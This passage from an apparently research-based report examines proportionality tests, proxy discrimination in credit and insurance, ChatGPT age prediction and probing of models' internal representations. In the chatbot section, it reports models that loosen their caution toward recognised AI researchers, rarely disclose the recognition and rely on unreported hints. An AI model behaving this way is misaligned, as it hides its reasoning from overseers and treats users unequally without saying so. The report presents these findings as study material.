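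An absolute limit applies regardless of the totals. One example is the ban on lenders using special category data. Another is the rule in the directive on air passengers that screening criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on health, religion and certain other characteristics. More generally, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any restriction of a right to respect the right's essence, whatever the restriction would achieve. If the pharmacy purchases in the lender's data reveal pregnancies, the full model would be ruled out even if it caught all 500 defaulters.

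A limit on unequal outcomes would be harder to defend. If no group could be wrongly refused at more than twice the overall rate, the full model would fail, because the group's rate of 22.6% is about three times the overall 7.2%. But any useful credit model refuses some groups more often than others, and the rate for creditworthy people with heavy debts would probably exceed the limit too. Most people would accept that result for debts and reject it for folic acid. They must therefore object to the reason for the refusals as well as the number, and whether that reason is acceptable is a question of normative relevance.

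The reduced model wrongly refuses 688 applicants, so it ranks just behind the full model when the harms are added up. It complies with the ban on special category data if the remaining purchases do not reveal pregnancies. A rule that favours the worst-off group cannot yet be applied, because the lender has not counted how many flagged applicants the model refuses.

European law does not prescribe any one of these rules. The EDPB's list of factors includes discrimination, the severity of the harm and the vulnerability of the people affected, so simply adding up refusals would not satisfy it, but the list does not specify a value for *w*.

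### Predicting the age of ChatGPT users

An absolute limit is attractive in the lender's case because little is lost by respecting it. Age prediction in ChatGPT is a harder case, because a company that refuses to guess which users are children will treat many children as adults.

OpenAI's announcement *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may also consider the general topics of conversations, and its estimate can override the date of birth a user gave. ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and advice on unhealthy dieting for users the system predicts are under 18. Since August 2026, these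 users get a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens, which also avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Protecting children looks like a legitimate interest, but the CJEU has not confirmed it for this kind of processing. In *Meta*, the German court asked whether the fact that a user is a minor could justify the tracking, but it did not explain how, so the CJEU declined to answer. In the same judgment, the CJEU called for particular attention to children when weighing interests, partly because they may not understand the risks of profiling. Age prediction profiles children in order to protect them, so concern for children weighs both for and against it.

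The system misclassifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the system misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults and that about 100 million weekly users were under age. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the annoyance of adults who were put in the teen version and had to hand over more personal data to get out of it. OpenAI gives no error rate for adults in its announcement or on its help page. An error rate of 5%, for example, would put 5 million of every 100 million adults in the teen version.

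Unless OpenAI improves its age-prediction model, reducing the number of children mistaken for adults will increase the number of adults mistaken for children, and vice versa. In an earlier plan, *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI admitted that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. When in doubt, it chooses the under-18 version. It therefore treats mistaking a child for an adult as the worse error, which is reasonable as long as misclassified adults can easily correct the mistake. They can do this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. This takes most people a few minutes, but it is a greater burden on someone who has no valid document or does not want to show their face.

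The case that inferring age is necessary is stronger than one might expect, because the alternatives have drawbacks. OpenAI could trust the date of birth that users enter, but a child can lie about it. It could give everyone the teen version until they proved their age, but then every adult who wanted the full version would have to do so, whereas the present system asks this mainly of those it suspects of being under 18. Inferring an attribute can thus be less intrusive than asking for it. OpenAI's earlier plan called parental controls the most reliable option for families until age prediction was ready, but they do little for children whose parents do not set them up.

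The gain depends on whether the protections work. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, based on more than 4,000 test prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but other protections failed, and some got worse when the teen version launched. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and the parent received no alert. If the system guesses a child's age correctly but the resulting protection does not work, OpenAI has profiled the child for little benefit. An assessor should therefore measure how much safer the children are, as well as how accurately the system guesses their age.

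The consequences of an error also depend on what the system controls. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic content, but The Decoder reported in March that the company had postponed it indefinitely. A 12% error rate could be acceptable in a system that adds some protection for most teenagers but too high in one that decides who may see erotic material.

Age prediction is easier to justify than the lender's flag, even though it affects far more people. It is meant to benefit the person whose age the system infers, and the EDPB allows such benefits to count. An adult mistaken for a teen can correct the error without taking anything from anyone else, and receives an email if the prediction moves an existing account into the teen version. A flagged loan applicant may never find out why the lender refused her. But an outside assessor can't complete the comparison unless OpenAI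 publishes the error rate for adults.

### Comparing things that have no common measure

The calculations for the lender compared refusals with refusals and left out the privacy of the 10,000 people whose card statements the lender reads. Many philosophers and lawyers object that nobody can weigh privacy against access to credit, because the two have no common unit. In 1988 the American judge Antonin Scalia likened this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If that is right, an assessor who says whether the gain outweighs the cost is only reporting a preference.

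One reply is that people can roughly compare unlike things without a common unit. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, proposes that judges rate both the burden on a right and the importance of the aim as light, moderate or serious. Making tobacco companies print health warnings is a light burden on their business, and the danger to smokers is serious, so the warnings are justified. The CJEU similarly allows serious intrusions to fight serious crime but only minor ones to fight ordinary crime.

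Grading works when the grades for intrusion and gain are far apart. Revealing pregnancies is a serious intrusion, and catching 15 more defaulters in 10,000 applications is a modest gain, so the full model fails. Grading does not help much with the reduced model, where both the intrusion and the gain might be moderate. Assessors can also disagree about the grades, although that is a more specific disagreement than whether the model is proportionate.

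Another reply is that the lender must choose a model, and its choice implies a rate of exchange. Compared with the basic model, the full one spares applicants 15 wrongful refusals but exposes 10,000 card statements. Anyone who prefers it for the applicants' sake must think that one wrongful refusal is at least as bad as having roughly 667 statements read. If each default avoided counts as much as a wrongful refusal, the figure falls to about 333. The lender has to defend the rate its choice implies. This comparison doesn't show that either rate is right, and a critic can fairly answer that people often have to choose without a good reason for their choice.

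The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether a company has published its balancing test. If the lender published the figure of 667, applicants could say whether they would accept that exchange, and a regulator could compare it with the rates other lenders use. Two assessors might still disagree about the right rate, but if they used the same rate and counted the refusals the same way, they would reach the same verdict.

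## Testing whether a feature stands in for a protected attribute

The calculations for the lender covered how many flagged applicants it refuses, but not why. If the full model treats their shopping as a sign of pregnancy, they have grounds to complain of discrimination even if the model does better on the totals. Discrimination law forbids basing certain decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it, as buying a cot can stand in for pregnancy.

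### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a lender often can't prevent discrimination by leaving a protected attribute out of its data. They call an attribute "directly predictive" if it holds information about the outcome that nothing else in the model's data captures more directly. If the lender withholds such an attribute, the model will rely on features that correlate with it, because training picks up any pattern that predicts the outcome, whatever the reason for the pattern. If the lender also bans the most obvious of these features, the model will rely more on less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz consider this use of proxies virtually inevitable.

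Pregnancy could be directly predictive for the invented lender. Parental leave may cut a household's income a few months after the loan, and bank statements don't show that fall in advance, but the purchase of a cot is a hint of it. If the lender knew next year's income, knowing about the cot would add little. Prince and Schwarcz accept that more data can sometimes reduce discrimination, because a firm that can measure what it cares about has less use for a stand-in.

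Calling proxy discrimination inevitable also assumes that the data are rich enough to contain a stand-in. The lender's basic model, which doesn't use card purchases, refuses flagged applicants at the same rate as applicants overall. Only the full model, which adds the purchases, refuses them more often. Prince calls proxy discrimination over pregnancy "essentially inevitable" in an opinion article on hiring, quoted in Skadden Fellowships' *Anya Prince Reports on Pregnancy Discrimination and the Rise of AI* (2024). Her reason is that American privacy law leaves so much data about reproductive health unprotected.

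Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases in which a feature is useful because of its link with the protected attribute. Suppose a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Many members probably have relatives with these cancers, so membership predicts claims because it carries genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans, but race is not what makes membership useful. An assessor could check this by adding each attribute to the model separately. Membership should stop predicting claims once the model includes applicants' genetic risk, but should predict them as well as before if the model includes race instead.

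### Several meanings of "proxy"

Tschantz (2022) finds in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that people who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is. The table applies the main meanings to the lender's flag.

| Meaning | What it claims | The lender's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature can reveal the attribute | 30% of flagged applicants are pregnant, compared with 0.8% of the rest |
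| Use | The model's output depends on the feature | True if *b* is not zero |
| Attribute unused | The attribute itself is not an input | True |
| Impact | People with the attribute fare worse | Likely, but the lender does not know who is pregnant |
| Use because of capacity | The model relies on the feature because it reveals the attribute | Unknown until someone adds pregnancy to the model |

So many features have the capacity to stand in for a protected attribute that finding one proves little. Almost any two facts about people correlate at least weakly, and the strength depends on which people the auditor examines. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An auditor who tries enough groups and measures can find that almost any feature is a proxy.

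A feature can correlate with a protected attribute, and a model can use it, without the feature being a proxy for that attribute. For example, the result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would certainly use it. But it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, because it bears on the illness much more directly than race does.

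Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct. Anyone who tries to ban it as such must define it very narrowly or prohibit almost all classification. This is a good reason not to treat a proxy test as a final judgment, but an assessor can still consider capacity and use to find features that need judging.

### A definition with two thresholds

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity and use in a definition that a computer can check. They treat a model as a program and examine its components, the intermediate results it calculates on the way to a decision. The quantity *h* is a component of the lender's model. A model has proxy use of a protected attribute if at least one component meets two conditions:

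1. Its association with the attribute is at least ε.
2. Its influence on the model's output is at least δ.

The assessor chooses both thresholds. Association is

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

where *X* is the component's value and *Z* is the attribute. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about the component once the attribute is known, *H*(*Z*|*X*) is the reverse, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each reveals the other perfectly.

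The formula works in both directions because nearly every model with many inputs would fail a one-way test. For example, someone may be able to infer a pregnancy from a whole card statement but could not infer the whole statement from the pregnancy, so the statement counts as a weak proxy at most.

To measure influence, the assessor picks two people at random and gives the first person the second person's value for the component, leaving everything else about the first person unchanged. Influence is the probability that this changes the first person's decision:

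ι = Pr[ *m*(*x*, *c*(*x*)) ≠ *m*(*x*, *c*(*x*′)) ]

Here *x* and *x*′ are the two people, *c* is the component and *m* is the rest of the model.

Datta and colleagues examine the program itself because its outputs alone can mislead. In one example, a bank uses postcodes to pick out white applicants for loans. It disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. The offers then show no association with race, even though the bank is sorting people by race. In another example, a bank lends in one mostly white area and one mostly Black area. The postcodes could reveal race, but the bank does not use them that way.

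There is a price for looking inside. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

- A model that relies on the attribute as an input has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with data that predict it perfectly does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
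- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

The definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts. A lender could hide a proxy by rewriting its model to break the proxy up, so the method assumes that the lender cooperates.

### Detection, judgement and repair

The procedure alternates between a computer and a person:

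1. The computer goes through the components, calculates the association and influence of each, and lists those that reach both thresholds. It needs a dataset that includes the protected attribute.
2. A person decides whether each listed use is acceptable.
3. For each unacceptable use, the computer replaces part of the component, or an expression close to it, with a constant. It picks the replacement that costs the least accuracy among those that bring association or influence down to the threshold.
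4. The computer repeats the search until it finds no unacceptable use.

Datta and colleagues tried this on census records of about 48,000 Americans. They removed gender, trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a high predicted income as an approved loan. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. The first question in this tree was about family relationships, and the possible answers included "husband" and "wife".

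The repair kept the question about relationships but replaced a later question about education with a constant, which made the relationship answer matter much less. The repaired tree met the thresholds, but part of it still separated husbands from others. Datta and colleagues say the ideal remedy would be to remove the gendered answers from the data, which requires someone to understand what the answers mean.

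Human judgement also determines which proxies count. According to Datta and colleagues, US law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even when the two are strongly correlated, because people choose their hairstyle. They also trained a decision tree on records of 125 Japanese credit applicants, again without gender. The tree first split applicants by whether they were unemployed, and this split had an association with gender of 0.020, four times that of the model's final decision. A reviewer might excuse the split as a business necessity, since an unemployed borrower may struggle to repay. That would be a judgement about normative relevance, which the association does not measure.

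The invented lender would have a weak case for business necessity, because the flagged applicants it refuses are, on average, less likely to default than the others it refuses. Of the 100 flagged applicants whom the full model refuses, 15 would default, compared with 300 of the other 900 it refuses.

### Linear models and a permitted variable

Searching every component becomes slow for large models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, give a faster search for linear regression models, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add the results. The lender's toy formula for the risk score has this form.

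In the linear version, a component can include any fraction of each term, such as all of the cot term and half of the folic acid term. Such a mixture may track pregnancy better than any single purchase does. Association is the square of the correlation between the component and the attribute. Influence is the component's variance (a measure of how much it differs between people) divided by the variance of the model's output. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is not negligible.

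The test also has an exception for business necessity. The assessor names one input that the model may use. A proxy is then acceptable if the component would not be a proxy without that input, and if the component is not much more strongly associated with the attribute than the permitted input is. The second condition stops a company from using a permitted input as cover for other inputs that make the component more revealing of the attribute.

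Yeom and colleagues looked for proxies for race in a model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, using police data from Chicago. They had no access to the model, so they trained a linear copy of it on records of 290,085 people. The copy explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. No component whose association with race was 0.05 or more had an influence above 0.01 on the copy's scores. When they permitted the use of gang membership, the strongest remaining proxy had an association with race of less than 0.033.

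That result depends on whether it was right to permit gang membership, the input most associated with race. Yeom and colleagues defend it as a plausible cause of involvement in violence, but a police record of gang membership may also reflect whom officers stop and question. An assessor can use the exception to see how much of the proxy use comes from one variable, but someone still has to justify using that variable.

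A model of violent crime in 1,994 American communities gave a very different result. Yeom and colleagues removed the inputs that directly measured race, leaving 90 inputs. The model still contained a component, made from 58 of these, that had an association of 0.85 with race and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. The strongest association for any single input was 0.73, so checking the inputs one at a time would have underestimated the problem. Permitting any one input made little difference, because others could take its place.

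### What an average hides

The lender's flag covers 4% of applicants. Its association with pregnancy is about 0.11 using Datta and colleagues' formula and about 0.17 using Yeom and colleagues' formula. Both figures look small on a scale from 0 to 1, but a flagged applicant is 36 times as likely to be pregnant as an unflagged one.

Suppose that flipping an applicant's flag, with everything else unchanged, would change 15% of decisions. Two randomly chosen applicants have different flags with a probability of 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 7.7%. The influence of the flag is therefore

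2 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.15 ≈ 1.2%.

If the assessor borrowed 0.05 for both thresholds, the flag's association would be above the threshold, but its influence would be well below it. The assessor would therefore report that the flag does not amount to proxy use.

Among the 400 flagged applicants, however, the 15% means that 60 lose a loan because of the flag, out of 100 refusals in the group. The average influence is low because flags are rare, so most random swaps are between two unflagged applicants and change nothing. Even if flipping the flag reversed every decision, its average influence would be only 7.7%. If the flag covered 1% of applicants and affected each of them just as badly, its average influence would be 0.3%. A model that mistreats a group therefore passes more easily when the group is smaller. An assessor should also measure influence among the flagged applicants alone and set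 a threshold for that figure.

Measures of association can hide a group in the same way. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examined the census records that Datta and colleagues used. The association between sex and family relationship was only 0.271, partly because many people were recorded as "not in family", an answer that men and women gave in similar numbers. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were male, and all but three of the 2,331 recorded as wives were female.

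### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under EU law, direct discrimination is treating somebody less favourably because of a protected attribute, and a company can almost never justify it. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

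The CJEU's ruling in *Test-Achats* (2011, case C-236/09) shows that predictive accuracy does little to justify direct discrimination. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt them where reliable statistics showed that sex affected risk. The court held the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, even though, as Weerts and colleagues point out, sex does help to predict insurance claims. The ruling left open what insurers could use instead, and the European Commission's later guidance allowed factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's distinction, and it raises the same difficulty of proving why a factor predicts claims.

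Most writers treat proxies as indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that some are direct, which would deprive the company of its justification. A claimant would have to show two things:

- Proxy capacity: the criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute.
- Proxy use: the criterion had a significant influence on the claimant's worse treatment.

In *Dekker* (1990), the CJEU treated a refusal to employ a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination. Such a refusal affects only women, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. British courts go further and require everyone disadvantaged by a criterion to have the attribute. They applied this test to a council swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man.

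The CJEU has been less strict, holding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs may discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts look for more than a statistical link between the criterion and the protected attribute. The courts often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the claimant but for that attribute.

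If the lender's file listed pregnancy as the reason for refusing a woman, she would have a clear case of direct discrimination. A claim based on the flag would be harder, because most of the people it covers are not pregnant and some may be men. The flag would fail the British test. A pregnant applicant could reply that she would not have bought folic acid and a cot but for her pregnancy. Courts have not settled how far a combination of features can count as one inextricably linked criterion. A claim of indirect discrimination would be safer. The lender would then have to justify the full model as proportionate, which would be difficult because the reduced model catches only three fewer defaulters.

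The legal test of use avoids the problem with averages because it concerns what happened to the individual claimant. Any of the 60 people who lost a loan because of the flag could satisfy it, even though the flag's overall influence is 1.2%. Weerts and colleagues add that their framework covers only the clearest cases, so a company should not treat a negative result as proof that there was no discrimination.

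American law depends more on intent. A lender that deliberately used purchase data to exclude pregnant women would be liable for disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz classify accidental proxy discrimination as disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule rejects disparate impact claims over credit, so under their classification a lender that uses a proxy by accident may escape liability.

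### Colorado's test for insurers

The state of Colorado has drafted an unusually exact numerical test. A 2021 statute, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises, forbids insurers to use outside data or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other attributes. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which the regulator published in September 2023, would turn this into a procedure for life insurers that use such data, including purchasing habits:

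1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. It compares approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. It may allow for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy.
3. It stops if the difference is not statistically significant (a *p*-value below 0.05) or is smaller than five percentage points.
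4. Otherwise it fits a statistical model of its decisions twice, with and without estimated race, and compares the weight on each item of outside data. If the weight on an item differs, that item counts as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must correct the problem.

A similar procedure applies to premiums, with a trigger of 5% above the average price.

The fourth step closely resembles the check in the Facebook example. If purchases matter less once the model includes race, they were probably carrying information about race. Tschantz warns that this inference can fail. Some standard methods split the weight equally between two equally informative inputs, so adding either one halves the weight on the other and makes each look like a proxy for the other. The draft also sets no tolerance, so any difference counts. With real data almost every weight will move a little, so an insurer that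 reached this step could see nearly all its outside data fail.

Many harmful models would never reach it. Suppose a regulator applied the five-point rule to the invented lender, half of whose applicants are women, and every flagged applicant is a woman. If the lender refuses unflagged men and women at the same rate, the full model refuses about 10.6% of women and 9.4% of men. The gap is just over one percentage point, so the test stops. If the regulator instead compares pregnant applicants with all others, and the model treats pregnant applicants like everyone else with the same flag, it refuses about 19% of them and 10% of the others, so the test continues. The choice of group therefore determines whether anyone examines the purchases.

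As of June 2026, no insurer had to run this test. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Colorado Division of Insurance had not yet adopted testing standards, and so did not require insurers to describe such tests in their annual reports. The Division had meanwhile extended its governance rules to car and health insurers. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have systems to correct unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Until the Division establishes those requirements, an important part of that duty cannot take effect.

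### The sensitive data that a test needs

Prince and Schwarcz want anti-discrimination law to allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect data on protected attributes, because nobody can test for proxy discrimination without it. This conflicts with data minimisation, under which a lender should not ask who is pregnant unless it needs to know in order to lend. Pregnancy is also special category data.

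Colorado's draft avoids asking applicants their race by having insurers guess it from names and addresses. The insurer therefore infers a sensitive attribute about every applicant to test whether its model does something similar. Some of the guesses are also wrong, which can make a real difference between groups harder to detect. No comparable method would identify pregnant applicants from their names and addresses, and guessing from their purchases would assume that purchases reveal pregnancy, which is what the test is meant to establish.

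The EU's AI Act resolves part of the conflict. The 2024 text lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that scores individuals' credit, process special category data to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use a system built by others, which would include the invented lender if it had bought its model. The consumer credit directive still bars the lender from using the answers to assess applicants, so it would have to keep them apart from its loan files.

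The lender can also make the test less intrusive by collecting sensitive data only for the half that needs it. It can measure the flag's influence by flipping the flag in the model, without knowing who is pregnant. It needs that information only to measure the flag's capacity to stand in for pregnancy, and a small sample will do. If the lender asked 100 flagged applicants and 100 others, it could expect about 30 pregnancies in the first group and one in the second, and it would not have to ask the remaining 9,800 applicants. Participation would have to be voluntary, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

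This works only for a proxy that the lender already suspects. To search for unknown proxies, the lender would need a random sample, and 1,000 people would include only about 20 who are pregnant. With so few, a search through thousands of combinations of purchases would find many that correlate with pregnancy only by chance. The lender would need a larger sample, or a second one to check its findings.

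### Which earlier tests would have found the proxy

The rule on special category data would have excluded the pharmacy purchases first, since anybody can recognise folic acid on a statement. The full model would also have failed the purpose test, but nobody would have discovered the proxy, and the lender could then have passed the test by rewording its form.

Contextual integrity would have identified the flag as a problem if the assessor had entered "pregnancy" as the information type. Measuring capacity and use gives the assessor grounds for that entry, which was previously a matter of opinion. The necessity test showed how little the pharmacy and baby-goods purchases add, but only because somebody suspected those categories and removed them together. Similarly, the comparison of wrongful refusals showed the harm only after somebody had separated the flagged applicants from the rest.

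All these tests would have been much less likely to detect the proxy if the purchases had no obvious link to pregnancy. Suppose the full model had instead picked up a combination of less wine, more taxis and a switch to unscented soap. No assessor would have thought to remove those three together. A search for proxy use could find them if the assessor knew of enough pregnant applicants.

If Prince and Schwarcz are right, the lender's reduced model may contain such a combination. The model still catches 12 of the 15 extra defaulters, and nobody has counted how many of the flagged applicants it refuses.

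## Testing for attributes the model learned without being asked

If the invented lender's reduced model combines purchases such as wine and soap into something like the quantity *h*, an assessor cannot tell from the list of inputs. The assessor has to look in the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes between its inputs and its output.

### How a model comes to represent an attribute

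The toy model learned *h* because it helped predict default. Similarly, a network that has to tell men from women in photographs needs measurements of faces, and those measurements may also help tell one person from another.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave early evidence that models can learn sensitive attributes they were not trained to predict. They trained small networks on simple tasks, then used probes to read such attributes from the networks' internal states.

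| Task of the original network | Attribute the probe predicts | Accuracy of guessing the commonest answer | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a mortality index from health records without age | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Tell men from women in photographs | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Tell men from women in photographs of 500 people | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Estimate a Twitter user's age from a tweet | Which of 151 users wrote it | 6.9% | 38.5% |

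Gender and race were almost unrelated in those photographs, so a correlation between task and attribute does not explain the result for race. Even when the training set contained faces of only one race, a probe could sort new faces into four races with about 61% accuracy.

A score above guessing does not prove that the network learned the attribute, because an internal state can preserve part of its input, from which a capable probe can infer the attribute itself. In a more informative experiment, Song and Shmatikov reused each trained network as the starting point for predicting the sensitive attribute from a small number of labelled examples, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same examples. For identity, the reused networks did better by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the gender classifier had learned something about telling people apart. For age in the health records,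 the results ranged from 1.2 points worse to 0.4 points better, although Song and Shmatikov write that the reused networks always did better. The health model probably preserved clues to age without learning much about it.

Song and Shmatikov also found that networks trained for different tasks develop very similar features in their early layers. They conjecture that varied data lead a network to learn general features that also serve other purposes. If so, a lender that trains a model on the spending of many different households should expect it to learn about more than credit risk.

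*Reading Race* (2021) describes models trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They could do so even when the images were cropped or degraded, although clinical experts could not. This shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a model trained to diagnose disease would represent it. But if a diagnostic model did use race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell.

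Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models inferred personal attributes from subtle cues in ordinary online posts and pictures. Those studies concern what a model can infer when somebody wants the answer, not whether a chatbot represents such attributes when its user only wants help with a holiday.

### What a chatbot represents about its user

By 2024 researchers had built a prototype dashboard that showed chatbot users what probes indicated about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes on several language models and found that all of them retained demographic facts users had stated, even when a model declined to repeat them. Stereotypes also led every model to assume genders that conflicted with what some users had said, so a user can tell a chatbot her gender and still receive answers based on a different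 assumption.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) question how researchers trained such probes. Earlier studies, including the dashboard, usually added artificial cues about the user to the prompt. When Holmov and colleagues trained probes this way on three open models, the probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on other prompts with cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations. A probe with a nearly perfect score may therefore detect only how a model registers a plain statement about the user, rather than anything the model inferred.

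Part of the drop may come from the labels. Nobody knew the true attributes of the people in the natural conversations, so Holmov and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about its user, such as whether the user's income was low, middle or high, and treated the answers as correct. Their probes therefore predict the model's answers, which may be wrong. The questions also had no option for when the conversation gave no clue. Each model's typical answers, given with little confidence, described an apolitical European man with a middle income.

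They then edited the internal state to see whether the answers changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, they shifted the state from its typical value for one answer, such as "male", towards its typical value for another. This changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, while random edits of the same size changed 13%. The targeted edits also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so they were far from precise.

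In a few open-ended examples, such edits changed a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story. One illustration, close to the holiday example from Monteiro and colleagues, shows a lower income estimate leading to cheaper travel suggestions. But the 78% figure is for direct questions about the user, and Holmov and colleagues do not report how often an edit changes ordinary advice.

There is evidence that behaviour changes in larger models too, without any editing. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models recognise people from an e-mail address in the prompt or from writing style. When the user appeared to be a known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and between the people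 recognised. Holmov and colleagues add that the models rarely mentioned recognising anyone.

An assessor therefore cannot simply ask a chatbot what it has inferred. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes an alternative in which a second model answers questions about the first model's internal state. This second model identified user attributes accurately and detected that models had relied on hints they did not report using.

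### From a probe to an intervention

An assessor could examine the lender's reduced model in five steps:

1. Collect labelled cases. Volunteers who resemble the lender's applicants say whether they are pregnant and supply the same records as an applicant would.
2. Run the model on each case, record its internal state, and train a probe on some of the cases. Test the probe on the others.
3. Train a probe of the same design on a control task, which has arbitrary labels.
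4. Alter the representation. For example, replace the relevant values for a pregnant volunteer with those of a similar volunteer who is not pregnant.
5. Check whether the decision changes, and whether a random edit of the same size would have changed it too.

Plain accuracy is a misleading score for the probe. If the probe made the same errors as the full model's flag, it would be right about roughly 9,640 of the 10,000 applicants, but labelling every applicant as not pregnant would be right about roughly 9,800. The assessor should instead average the share of pregnant applicants identified, 60%, and the share of other applicants correctly cleared, 97.1%. The probe then scores 78.6%, and the useless rule of labelling everyone as not pregnant scores 50%.

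For the control task, the assessor could randomly label every shop A or B and train the probe to predict the label of each applicant's favourite shop. These labels have nothing to do with credit, so training would not have led the model to represent them. If the probe predicts them as well as it predicts pregnancy, its success with pregnancy reflects the probe's power more than what the model learned. The assessor could also run the pregnancy probe on an untrained copy of the model as a further check.

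A probe that passes these checks shows that somebody can read the attribute from the internal state, but not that the model uses it. In the toy formula for the risk score, a probe could read *h* perfectly even if *b* were zero. The assessor chose the target and trained the probe, and no part of the lender's model needs to combine the same numbers in the same way. Anyone can look up *b* in the toy formula, but a large network has no such number, so the assessor has to intervene.

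An intervention on a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use the feature that way. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar name, the feature ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. Pushing it strongly upwards raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high value that occurs naturally raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

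Che and Li therefore exchange natural values between matched inputs. Let *c*₁ be an input that produces the behaviour and *c*₀ a similar input that does not, with feature values *Z*₁ and *Z*₀. *Y*(*c*, *Z*) is the behaviour on input *c* when the feature has value *Z*, and Δ is the average natural difference in behaviour between the two inputs. Then, taking averages over many pairs,

share installed = [*Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₀, *Z*₀)] / Δ

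share removed = [*Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₁) − *Y*(*c*₁, *Z*₀)] / Δ

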